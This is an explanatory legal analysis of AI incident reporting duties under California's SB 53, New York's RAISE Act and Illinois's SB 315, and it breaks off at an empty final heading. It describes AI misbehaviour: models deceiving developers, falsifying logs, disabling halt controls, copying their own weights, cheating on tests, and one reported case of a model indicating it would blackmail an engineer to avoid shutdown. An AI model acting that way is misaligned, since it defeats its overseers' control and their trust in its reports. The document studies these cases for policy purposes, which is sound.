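# Critical safety incident reporting under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

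## Which laws and which developers are covered

California and New York each require developers of the most compute-intensive AI models to tell a state office when one of those models plays a part in a serious event. California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Reports under SB 53 go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters, and reports under the RAISE Act will go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services (the DFS office). Both laws call these events "critical safety incidents" and define four kinds, three of which require that harm has already happened.

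### From a vetoed bill to three state laws

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a predecessor to SB 53 that would have put much heavier duties on the same group of companies. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 left out SB 1047's provisions on safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, a 72-hour window for reporting incidents, the ability to shut a model down completely, and penalties that scaled with the cost of computing.

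In the same month as the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead a study of how the state should approach the technology. The study led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published on 17 June 2025. It takes no position on any particular bill, but it has a chapter on adverse event reporting, which aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already use to collect accounts of things that went wrong.

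They said that anyone setting up such a system has to decide which events count, what a report contains, who must or may file one, and who can see it. They advised starting with "a tightly defined set of harms" and revising the criteria as reports came in, because systems elsewhere had begun too broad and the useful reports got lost among the rest. They favoured requiring developers to report and allowing users to do so. They wanted reports to go to agencies with expertise in the relevant field, and they thought existing regulatory powers could deal with many of the problems reported.

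The paper acknowledges that reviewing reports takes staff and money, citing an estimate in the billions of dollars over ten years for the federal cybersecurity agency's mandatory scheme. Companies and professionals also underreport even when reporting is compulsory, as happened with reactions to vaccines. According to the paper, reporting is therefore likely to work best where the reporter shares an interest in fixing the problem, or where the law offers some protection in return for candour.

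SB 53 adopted much of this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in an analysis written for a hearing on 11 September 2025, described the bill as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations, and as much narrower than SB 1047. The bill uses the mixed model, in which developers must report incidents and members of the public may, and it starts with a narrow scope. Legislators narrowed it further with late amendments that dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to cases of actual harm. Bommasani et al. suggested that lawmakers might let agencies widen the reporting criteria themselves, but SB 53 does not give Cal OES that power. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

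New York's legislature passed its own, stricter RAISE bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would follow. The amendments came on 27 March 2026 and replaced the entire text. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, now match California's almost word for word, although New York kept a shorter deadline for reports.

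Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to undergo audits and publish a safety framework start in 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI, a requirement California had dropped twice. In the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that went forward for a final vote, the definition of a critical safety incident is the same as in the other two states, and reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes the aim as a national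 standard that the states build among themselves, which already looks about right for the definition of an incident.

### The compute line

Coverage under all three laws depends first on whether a model is a frontier model, meaning a "foundation model" trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A system that only predicts the weather would therefore not qualify, however much computing its training used.

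President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, while the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. SB 53 has no cost requirement, but the version of SB 1047 that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed combined the 10^26 threshold with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million.

What goes into the total matters more than it used to, because developers now do a growing share of their training after the first run. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward for good answers) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. New York's text has the same clause. Suppose a company trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations. That is 70 percent of the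 threshold, and the company owes nothing. It then spends 4 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning to turn the base model into a system that reasons through problems at length. The sum is

7 × 10^25 + 4 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26,

and the result is a frontier model, though neither stage would have made it one alone. SB 1047 handled the later stage differently. It had a separate line of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning, but only for fine-tuning a model that was already over the main threshold, so this company's reinforcement learning would not have triggered it.

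A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has "initiated the training" of one with the intention of using more than 10^26 operations. A company that starts a run planned at 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day. The company in the example becomes one at the latest when it starts the reinforcement learning that it expects to take the total over the threshold. Developers must report incidents that pertain to their frontier models, but the text doesn't make clear whether a model still in training, with 6 × 10^25 operations used so far, already counts as one. The definition is in the past tense (the model "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations), but the reference to a developer who has only begun training "a frontier model" suggests that an unfinished model counts.

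A similar question arises with models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numerical parameters, set during training, that determine a model's output, and anyone with a copy can run the model and train it further. If a small firm downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it slightly, the modified model's total exceeds the threshold. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the small firm has used hardly any. The better reading is that it owes no reports. Bommasani and colleagues had flagged the treatment of those who modify someone else's model as a problem lawmakers would need to address.

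### The revenue line and what turns on it

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The revenue need not come from AI. A small laboratory owned by a corporation with revenue above the threshold therefore counts as large once it qualifies as a frontier developer, while an independent start-up with billions in investment but little revenue does not. Earlier versions of SB 53 set the threshold at $100 million.

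Size decides most of the duties in these laws, but the incident report is one of the few that every frontier developer owes.

| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | every frontier developer | every frontier developer |
| Publish basic facts about each newly released model | every frontier developer | every frontier developer |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | every frontier developer | every frontier developer |
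| Publish, and comply with, a framework for managing catastrophic risk | large only | large only |
| Send the state office summaries of risk assessments for internal use | large only | large only |
| File an ownership statement and pay a share of the office's costs | no such duty | large only |

Developers submit the summaries in the fifth row every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set, which in New York the office must approve. The summaries cover internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own model inside the company, including before release. Neither statute defines "internal use", but both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is evaluation. A developer can therefore use a model internally for months, and share it with evaluators, without publishing any document about it. During that time, the summaries and any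 incident reports are the state's main source of information under these laws.

Large and small frontier developers have the same reporting duty in the first row, but the penalties differ. SB 53's penalty clause, which allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, applies to "a large frontier developer" that fails to report an incident, and the RAISE Act's penalty clause has the same restriction. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue must therefore report incidents but, under these two clauses, faces no fine for failing to do so. The California legislature's findings in SB 53 acknowledge that smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be needed.

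### Catastrophic risk

Both statutes use the term "catastrophic risk" to set what the frameworks and summaries must address, and two of the four kinds of reportable incident depend on it. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. The model need not be the sole cause, but the harm must arise from a single incident. A thousand unconnected thefts of $2 million each would not qualify, even though they total $2 billion.

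The incident must also involve the model in one of three listed behaviours:

- helping someone, at the level of an expert, to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is a cyberattack or that would, if a human did it, be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

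The second item covers only conduct that no human supervises. If a criminal group directs a model step by step through an attack on a bank, the attack falls outside that item, even if the loss exceeds $1 billion. The same attack by an unsupervised agent falls within it. The third item requires no crime or weapon, only the evasion of control, but the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion still apply.

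Three kinds of risk do not count. The first is risk from information that the model outputs but that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a poison recipe in an old chemistry textbook. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk of harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Under a separate section, a fall in the value of equity is not damage to property, so a $50 billion drop in a company's market value would not by itself meet the $1 billion threshold. Property does include intangible property, which leaves room for arguments about stolen data or code.

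### New York's territorial limit and its exemptions

The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated, in whole or in part, in New York State. This limit excludes almost no chatbots on general sale, since New Yorkers use them, but it could matter for unreleased models. If a company trains and runs a model only in California, and an incident occurs before anyone in New York has used the model, the company could reasonably argue that it doesn't have to report the incident to the DFS office. SB 53 has no similar clause, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the California law may therefore apply to developers based outside the state.

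New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, and the Empire AI Consortium, through which the state's research institutions share computing power. California has no such exemption, but this makes little practical difference at present because a single training run at the threshold costs in the high tens of millions of dollars, according to an estimate in *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on an earlier version of the bill.

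### Which companies this means

Neither state has published a list of covered developers, and outside estimates disagree. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that there are about five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also says that no current model reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations, which it places several orders of magnitude beyond current training runs. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a company is not covered unless it has trained or begun training such a model.

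The second claim is almost certainly wrong. The research group Epoch AI estimates training compute from hardware, training time and published details. Its mid-2025 list put xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 operations and marked the figure as high-precision. The public evidence for coverage is therefore clearest for xAI, which Brookings does not name. Epoch put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but called that figure speculative and gave a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes values on both sides of the threshold. It put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the threshold, whereas *SB 53 FAQs* names OpenAI and xAI as the only developers publicly known to have passed it.

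Much of this disagreement comes from the method. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this approach on models of known size, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would move GPT-4.5 to about 1.4 × 10^26. Epoch gave no figure for models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. The statutory total, which includes reinforcement learning, is also hardest for outsiders to estimate for these models.

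Epoch AI projected around 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, when New York's law takes effect. It has also measured training compute for frontier language models growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer whose best model used 3 × 10^25 operations would pass 10^26 in roughly nine months. The 2025 lists are therefore better read as a minimum, at least for the companies that kept scaling up. However, Brookings reports that some observers worry a sharp threshold gives firms a reason to stay just below it.

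Bommasani and colleagues weighed this trade-off before the legislature chose its thresholds. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply, but outsiders cannot easily check the figure. They pointed to an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, so few reported anything. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to weigh both considerations when it advises the legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether the definitions still fit. Revenue is easier to verify than compute, but it matters only once a developer is over the compute threshold.

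New York will soon have a partial public list of covered developers. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and the DFS office must publish the names of those that have filed. The list will leave out frontier developers with revenue below $500 million, which must also report incidents.

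## The four kinds of incident that must be reported

SB 53 requires a report only if an event meets every element of at least one of the four categories in section 22757.11(d) of the California Business and Professions Code. All four concern frontier models, so a similar event involving a model below the compute threshold does not require a report.

| Category | What has to happen | What harm has to follow |
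|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unauthorized access to, modification of or copying out of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic risk | The materialization of a catastrophic risk | "Harm", with no amount given |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | None |

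Deception is therefore the only category that can apply before anyone has suffered harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026) also conclude, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, that three of the four categories require actual harm.

An earlier version of SB 53 required developers to report more incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced its wording in an analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025. Any unauthorized access to a model's weights was reportable, whether or not it hurt anyone, and so was any deception of the developer outside a test for deception. Loss of control counted even if it damaged only property. The committee also proposed, with the agreement of the bill's author, a fifth category for the first time a model reached one of the danger thresholds in the developer's own safety protocol. By 5 September the fifth category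 had been removed, the weights category required death or injury, and deception had to show materially increased risk. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the shift to actual harm among several changes that answered "opposition concerns". The deletions are evidence of what the final wording covers.

SB 53 defines "model weight", "property" and "deploy" but not "loss of control", "deceptive techniques" or "materially increased". Cal OES cannot issue binding definitions of these terms, because SB 53 lets it adopt regulations only to designate equivalent federal rules. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. In practice, a developer's lawyers first decide what the terms mean, and a court has the final say if a case gets that far.

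### Stolen or altered weights

The weights category applies when someone, without authorization, accesses a model's weights, modifies them or exfiltrates them (copies them out of the developer's systems), and this results in death or bodily injury. The injury can be minor. The definition of catastrophic risk counts only "serious" injury, but this category omits that word, so a broken wrist would qualify.

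"Unauthorized" presumably means without the developer's permission. People who download published weights have that permission, so the open release of a model falls outside this category whatever they later do with it. An employee with a legitimate login who copies the weights for a competitor presumably doesn't have it. The text doesn't limit the category to human thieves, so a model that copied its own weights to an outside server would also fit, provided that someone got hurt as a result.

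"Results in" is harder to interpret. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights in March, remove its safety training, and in November use it to plan an attack that injures three people. Removing the training is realistic, since a thief with full control of a model can train its safeguards away, as Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). On a loose reading, the theft resulted in the injuries if the attack would not have happened without the stolen model. A stricter reading would count only injuries caused directly by the break-in, but copying a file hardly ever injures anyone, so the category would be almost empty. The looser reading is probably right.

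This duty is odd, though, because the developer knows about the theft but would have to learn about the injury, and its link to the theft, from somebody else. The stolen copy runs on the thieves' machines, where the developer has no logs and can't see what the model is doing. Police investigating the November attack are likely to discover the link before the developer does.

### Harm from a catastrophic risk

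This category covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk." Its scope depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which sets thresholds of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion and includes only foreseeable risks. A disaster that nobody could reasonably have anticipated therefore falls outside this category, however many people it kills.

On the strict reading, a risk materializes only when the harm itself happens, so nothing is reportable until the toll passes the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Deaths and serious injuries are added together, so eleven deaths and forty serious injuries would qualify, for a total of 51 people. Casualties are not combined with damage, so an incident with thirty deaths and $900 million in damage would fall short. Arnold and Llerena assume the strict reading, without arguing for it, when they put the top of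 the required range of harm at the full 50 people or $1 billion.

The broad reading treats those numbers as a measure of the danger, and "harm" as whatever damage the danger actually caused. An engineer might warn that a dam could burst and drown a town, and the dam might then burst on a night when most of the town is away, killing two people. Most of us would say that the risk had materialized and that the two deaths were harm resulting from it. By the same logic, the release of a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds would count even if it injured only a few. A release that could never have hurt more than a dozen people would still not count, because it was not a catastrophic risk.

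There is a respectable case for the broad reading. The drafters wrote "harm" when they could have repeated the numbers. The California Legislature also directed courts to construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes, and it found that reporting keeps authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". The September committee analysis offers weaker support. Its example of an incident serious enough for immediate notice to law enforcement is a developer's discovery that its model "helped develop a bioweapon", which may not yet have hurt anyone. But an unused weapon has caused no harm, so the incident would not qualify even under the broad reading, and the committee had used the same sentence in July, when the list of incidents was longer. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) refers to "harm resulting from a catastrophic risk",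 which drops the word "materialization" and gives no number. However, a law firm's loose paraphrase for clients would carry little weight in court.

The structure of the definition weighs against the broad reading. The drafters set a low threshold, "death or bodily injury", in the categories on either side of this one, and could have done the same here. The broad reading would also largely undo the legislators' decision to remove property damage from the loss-of-control category. Suppose an agent evades its developer's control and wipes $2 million of records on a system where it could have done more than $1 billion of damage. The incident isn't reportable under the loss-of-control category, because that category no longer covers property damage. On the broad reading it would be reportable anyway, as harm from a materialized risk of a model evading control. A court might also hesitate to fine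 a company for breaching a duty that the text doesn't make plain.

The strict reading is more likely, though not by much in California. If it is right, this category will rarely produce a report. Arnold and Llerena object that laws limited to massive harm give officials no new information. That is slightly overstated, because after a mass poisoning the authorities would know about the deaths but might not know that a model had helped the poisoner. The developer's records of the conversations could be the only evidence of that help.

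### Loss of control

This kind of incident requires a loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. "Loss of control" has at least three plausible meanings.

The narrowest reading of "loss of control" is evasion, in which a model acts to escape the people overseeing it. The definition of catastrophic risk uses similar wording, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". But the drafters wrote "loss" in the incident definition, and a court would normally assume that they meant something different by it. The people in charge can lose control through a bug, even if the model does nothing to escape them.

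A wider meaning of "loss of control" is that nobody can direct or stop the model, for whatever reason. California's findings support this meaning, because they refer to risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions" and give AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. Hacking and biological attacks are the malicious uses, which leaves loss of control as the malfunction.

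The widest meaning of "loss of control" comes from the background section of the committee's September analysis, which applies the term to models that operate harmfully "without the direct control of a human overseer". Taken literally, that would make every injury by an unsupervised agent reportable, even if the agent did what its operator set it up to do. This is probably too wide, because a company that chooses to let an agent run unattended has given up control rather than lost it.

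None of these meanings specifies whose control matters. A customer may be unable to stop an agent that the developer could switch off in a second. Someone may hijack an agent by planting instructions in a web page it reads, in which case control has passed to another person and the agent hasn't escaped. The term could cover both cases. It also has no minimum duration, so a lapse of ninety seconds might count. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the effort and time needed to regain control would help give the term a practical meaning, but a developer has to decide whether to report before any outside investigation has established those facts.

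SB 53 uses several phrases for causation, and the differences matter. A catastrophic risk is one to which a model would "materially contribute", a theft of weights must be one that "results in" injury, and a loss of control must be "causing" it. Suppose an agent that has escaped its developer's control encrypts a hospital's records, the hospital diverts an ambulance, and the patient dies on the longer journey. The agent materially contributed to the death, but lawyers could disagree about whether the loss of control caused it.

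Financial losses are easier to classify. If an agent outside anyone's control drained $400 million from bank accounts, the incident would not be reportable under this category, because nobody was injured. On the strict reading, it would not be reportable as a catastrophic risk either, because the loss is below the $1 billion threshold.

### Deception of the developer

The deception category has no harm requirement, and it makes up for that with five other conditions, all of which must hold:

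- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques;
- it uses them against its own developer;
- it does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
- this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour;
- the manner of it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Whether a model used "deceptive techniques" could depend on its intent or on the effect of what it did. If it depends on intent, a developer has to decide what its model was trying to do, and researchers don't agree on how to establish that or on whether the question makes sense. If effect is enough, a model that writes an inaccurate status message by mistake might qualify, though the phrase "to subvert" would rule it out. Arnold and Llerena regard deception as notoriously hard to define for this reason, and add that an apparently deceptive act can also be read as a system using every available means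 to finish its task. A workable middle position is to look for concealment, such as an altered record, a disabled alarm, or a false answer to a direct question about what the model did. Developers can inspect this evidence without a theory of machine intention.

The developer must be the target, a requirement that is easy to overlook. If an agent at a bank hides its errors from the bank, it has deceived the developer's customer, and the incident isn't reportable unless the agent also defeated the developer's own monitoring. Deceiving outside evaluators raises a similar problem. Arnold and Llerena recount that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier systems, found models that "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and that one model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. METR is not the developer, and faking a piece of work isn't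 the same as subverting controls.

The exception for evaluations covers only tests "designed to elicit this behavior". If a developer tests a model's hacking skills and the model unexpectedly falsifies its activity record, the exception doesn't apply, because the test wasn't designed to elicit deception. Arnold and Llerena take this view of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which grew out of a test of offensive cyber skills, but Cal OES said the intrusion was not reportable.

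Under these conditions, SB 53 would not require a report of four incidents that worried legislators to begin with, even with a model above the compute line. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described them in its September analysis. GPT-4, during testing, told a worker it had tried to hire online that it was a person with impaired vision, so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. A model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for its successor. Models losing at chess hacked the opposing program. Claude 4, in a staged scenario, indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut off. The first and third incidents don't qualify because their targets were a gig worker and an opposing chess program. The other two don't qualify because they happened in experiments built to see how a model would respond to replacement.

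The remaining condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the one most likely to decide real cases. The increase could be measured against earlier models, a world without this model, or the developer's own assessment from the day before. The word "demonstrates" favours the last of these, since an event demonstrates something by changing what an observer has reason to believe. A model can therefore meet the condition without having changed. If a developer finds that a model has been quietly disabling an alarm for six months, the danger is no greater than it was last week, but the developer now has proof that the danger is greater than it had assessed.

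"Materially" has no numerical threshold. Suppose a developer had put the yearly chance of a catastrophic incident at 1 in 100,000 and, after discovering the deception, raises it to 2 in 100,000. The estimate has doubled but is still tiny, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the increase is material. Large developers have one natural yardstick, because SB 53 requires them to publish the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. Deception that moves a model across one of those thresholds would be hard to describe as immaterial. Smaller developers needn't publish any thresholds.

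Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, and they point out that most improvements in capability also raise the potential consequences of a model's actions. Their broader complaint is that a developer often can't tell whether an event shows increased risk until someone has investigated it, and a report is meant to start that investigation. If the duty to report arises only once the answer is known, the report can do little to start the investigation.

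### Four invented cases

If hackers copy the complete weights of a frontier model, the developer has no duty to report the theft in either state until it learns that someone has been injured as a result. This is true even if the developer knows that the thieves work for a hostile intelligence service. The one exception is that the deception category could apply without an injury if the model arranged the copying itself and fed false data to the monitoring system while it did so. Under the July 2025 wording, the theft alone would have triggered the duty to report.

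In the next case, a developer lets an agent operate robotic equipment in its own laboratory. The agent disables the software that lets staff halt it and keeps the equipment moving, and a robotic arm breaks a technician's wrist. The developer must report this, because the agent evaded control and nobody could stop it, which fits every plausible meaning of "loss of control", and one injury is enough. If the arm had missed the technician and smashed a $3 million microscope, the developer would not have to report it, because nobody was injured. If the agent had disabled nothing and the halt command had failed because an engineer had deleted a file, the answer would depend on whether "loss of control" includes malfunctions, which it probably does in California.

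It is unclear whether a developer must report a model that falsifies its logs during ordinary internal use. The law certainly covers internal use, because Cal OES's reporting mechanism must record whether an incident was associated with it. Writing false entries in a record the developer relies on for monitoring is deceptive on most readings, it is aimed at the developer, and nobody designed a test to provoke it. Whether the incident is reportable then depends on whether it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and so on what the model was hiding. If a coding assistant logs a test as passed without running it, the work is sloppy or dishonest, but it has little bearing on the chance of 50 deaths and probably isn't reportable. An incident probably is reportable if an agent with access to the company's network deletes entries showing that it connected to servers it wasn't allowed to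 reach. The agent has hidden the connection from the people responsible for blocking it, and evading the developer's control is one of the three behaviours in the definition of catastrophic risk. The developer could still argue that the agent had no realistic path to harm on that scale.

Finally, a man with a paid account persuades a model to help him make a toxic gas, which he releases in a railway station, injuring twelve people. Nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model in any ordinary sense, and the model did not deceive its developer, so only the catastrophic-risk category could apply. On the strict reading, the developer doesn't have to report the incident, because fewer than 51 people were hurt. On the broad reading, it does if the release could foreseeably have killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, the model's help was at expert level, and the same instructions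 were available only from foundation models. The case is unclear, but the developer probably doesn't have to report it.

If the man in the station attack had used a stolen copy of the model, the attack would have been reportable. The twelve injuries would then have resulted from the theft of weights, and the weights category requires only one injury. The harm would be the same, but it would have to be reported because of how he obtained the model. It is hard to believe that anyone intended this.

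### How New York's text differs

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), which became the RAISE Act as amended, lists the four categories in the same words and order as California's law. The only differences are in numbering, capitalization and punctuation, plus an "or" before the last category. The definition of catastrophic risk is also the same, except that New York spells out "fifty" and "one billion dollars". On the text alone, all four invented cases therefore have the same result under both laws.

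The surrounding provisions are less alike, and some of them affect how a court or agency might read the shared words.

| Provision | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of interpretation | Courts must construe the act liberally | No such clause |
| Finding on catastrophic risks | Refers to malicious uses and malfunctions, and gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples | Refers to catastrophic risks, with no examples |
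| Finding on what reports allow the government to do | "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" | "monitor effectively" |
| Finding on incident reporting systems | They enable monitoring of impacts after release | They facilitate "understanding and monitoring" of those impacts |
| Critical safety incidents in models below the compute line | Developers are encouraged to report them | No such clause |
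| Blame for the harm | No clause | A large developer may assert that another person, entity or factor was responsible |

The first two rows matter most. The broad reading of the catastrophic-risk category gets much of its support from California's liberal-construction clause, which a lawyer in New York could not rely on. The malfunction reading of "loss of control" relies on a California finding whose examples New York left out. A New York court could still consider California's findings, because New York's text plainly copies California's, but it would not have to. New York's definition will therefore probably be slightly narrower, even though the wording is identical.

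New York's clause on blame is in the violations section of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. It could become important when an injury has several causes, as with the diverted ambulance. The clause preserves an argument that a developer could probably have made anyway. It does not exempt developers from reporting, and a developer that relied on it to stay silent would be taking a risk. New York's DFS office may adopt rules to implement the act, which gives the state a way to reduce uncertainty about its law that California lacks.

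### The argument over a short list

The main defence of the short list is that it keeps reports few and serious. Bommasani and colleagues had advised the state to begin with a tightly defined set of harms, and Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called the incidents "carefully defined" in his statement to the Assembly committee. At a hearing on 11 September he called the whole bill "very light touch", according to the San Francisco Public Press. An injury is also easier for a company to establish and an outsider to check than a worrying pattern in a log file. That matters because a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for missing a report. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, complained in September that the fine could fall on paperwork errors. In objecting to the bill's whistleblower rules, they also argued that researchers disagree about what counts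 as a risk, and asked for a bright line.

A single injury is enough to require a report in the weights and loss-of-control categories. That threshold is far below the scale of a catastrophe and lower than critics sometimes suggest. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* described reporting as a way for governments to step in before harms from stolen weights or a runaway agent become catastrophic.

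That purpose is difficult to reconcile with requiring an injury before stolen weights must be reported. Alexandra Tsalidis, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, told the San Francisco Public Press that such a theft should alarm officials and the public, since the whole model is then no longer secure and the injuries come afterwards. Arnold and Llerena agree that model theft and loss of control should be reportable without harm. The authorities could do most in the weeks between a theft and the first injury, by searching for the copy or warning likely targets, but SB 53 requires no incident report for a theft until someone is hurt. The act does require large developers to publish a description of how they secure unreleased weights, and its whistleblower chapter counts thefts of weights that damage only property.

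The worry about too many reports is a weak reason to leave out thefts that cause no death or injury. Few companies are covered, and theft of an entire frontier model is presumably rare, so a duty to report thefts would produce few reports. The worry has more force against the July wording, which covered all "unauthorized access". A company would have had to report to the state whenever an engineer opened a weights file without the right permission, and large companies may have many such lapses. Legislators could have dealt with that by dropping access and keeping theft, but instead they added the requirement of death or injury to all three acts.

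The July committee analysis quotes a passage in which Bommasani and colleagues include near misses among the things that reporting systems in other industries reveal. Woodside, who supported the final bill, called its transparency requirements "evidence-generating policy" and said that nobody really knows yet what the harms from AI will be. If the aim is to gather evidence, near misses are some of the best available, but the final definition excludes them except in the deception category.

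No one has publicly explained the change. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the amendments resulted from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the newspaper asked why particular lines had changed and who had been involved, a spokesperson said the office was unable to answer.

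## How New York's reporting duty changed from the 2025 bill to the 2026 amendments

The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report a theft of model weights within three days, whether or not the theft had hurt anyone. The March 2026 amendments replaced the bill's list of incidents with California's narrower one.

### The "safety incident" of 2025

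The 2025 bill called a reportable event a "safety incident". A "known incidence of critical harm", meaning a disaster that had already happened, always counted. So did four kinds of lesser event, on one condition. In the text that the New York State Senate published as S6953-B, they were:

- a frontier model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested;
- theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access or escape of a frontier model's weights;
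- critical failure of any technical or administrative control, including controls on modifying the model;
- unauthorized use of a frontier model.

An event qualified only if it occurred in a way that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property, caused or materially enabled by a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. The harm had to come about through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that, if done by a human, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

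The bill included unauthorized access on its list but limited reporting to events that showed an increased danger, which addressed the worry about too many reports. For example, a teenager who borrows a parent's account is making unauthorized use of a frontier model, but that is not evidence that 100 people are now more likely to die. If a hostile intelligence service had a complete copy of the weights, that would be evidence of such a risk.

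Several events that SB 53 leaves out would have counted under the 2025 bill. If hackers had copied a model's complete weights, the developer would have had to report it within 72 hours, because whoever holds the weights can train the safeguards away. An agent that disabled its own halt command and then smashed a microscope, injuring no one, would have shown both unrequested behaviour and a failure of controls. Its ability to disable the command is also decent evidence of a higher risk. The gas attack in the railway station would probably have been reportable as unauthorized use if the developer's terms forbade what the man did, so it would have made little difference whether he had paid for the model or stolen it.

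Like SB 53's definition, the 2025 bill's set no baseline for the increase in risk. It also lacked the word "materially", so on a literal reading even a tiny increase was enough. The definition had no exception for evaluations either. Developers run tests to provoke dangerous behaviour, and a model that did something alarming and unrequested during a test would arguably have provided the evidence the bill required. The developer would then have had to report the result or decide that a test result isn't an "incident".

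A clause in the 2025 bill about misuse by people made this problem worse. Harm that a person used a model to inflict counted as critical harm only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. Reporting such misuse would therefore have come close to admitting that the developer should have stopped it, so a well-advised company would have been slow to report. The March 2026 text has no such clause.

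Only a "large developer" had to report, meaning a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. It had to report within 72 hours of learning of an incident, or of learning enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred. Reports went to both the Attorney General, who could sue over violations, and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services.

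### The same wording in SB 1047

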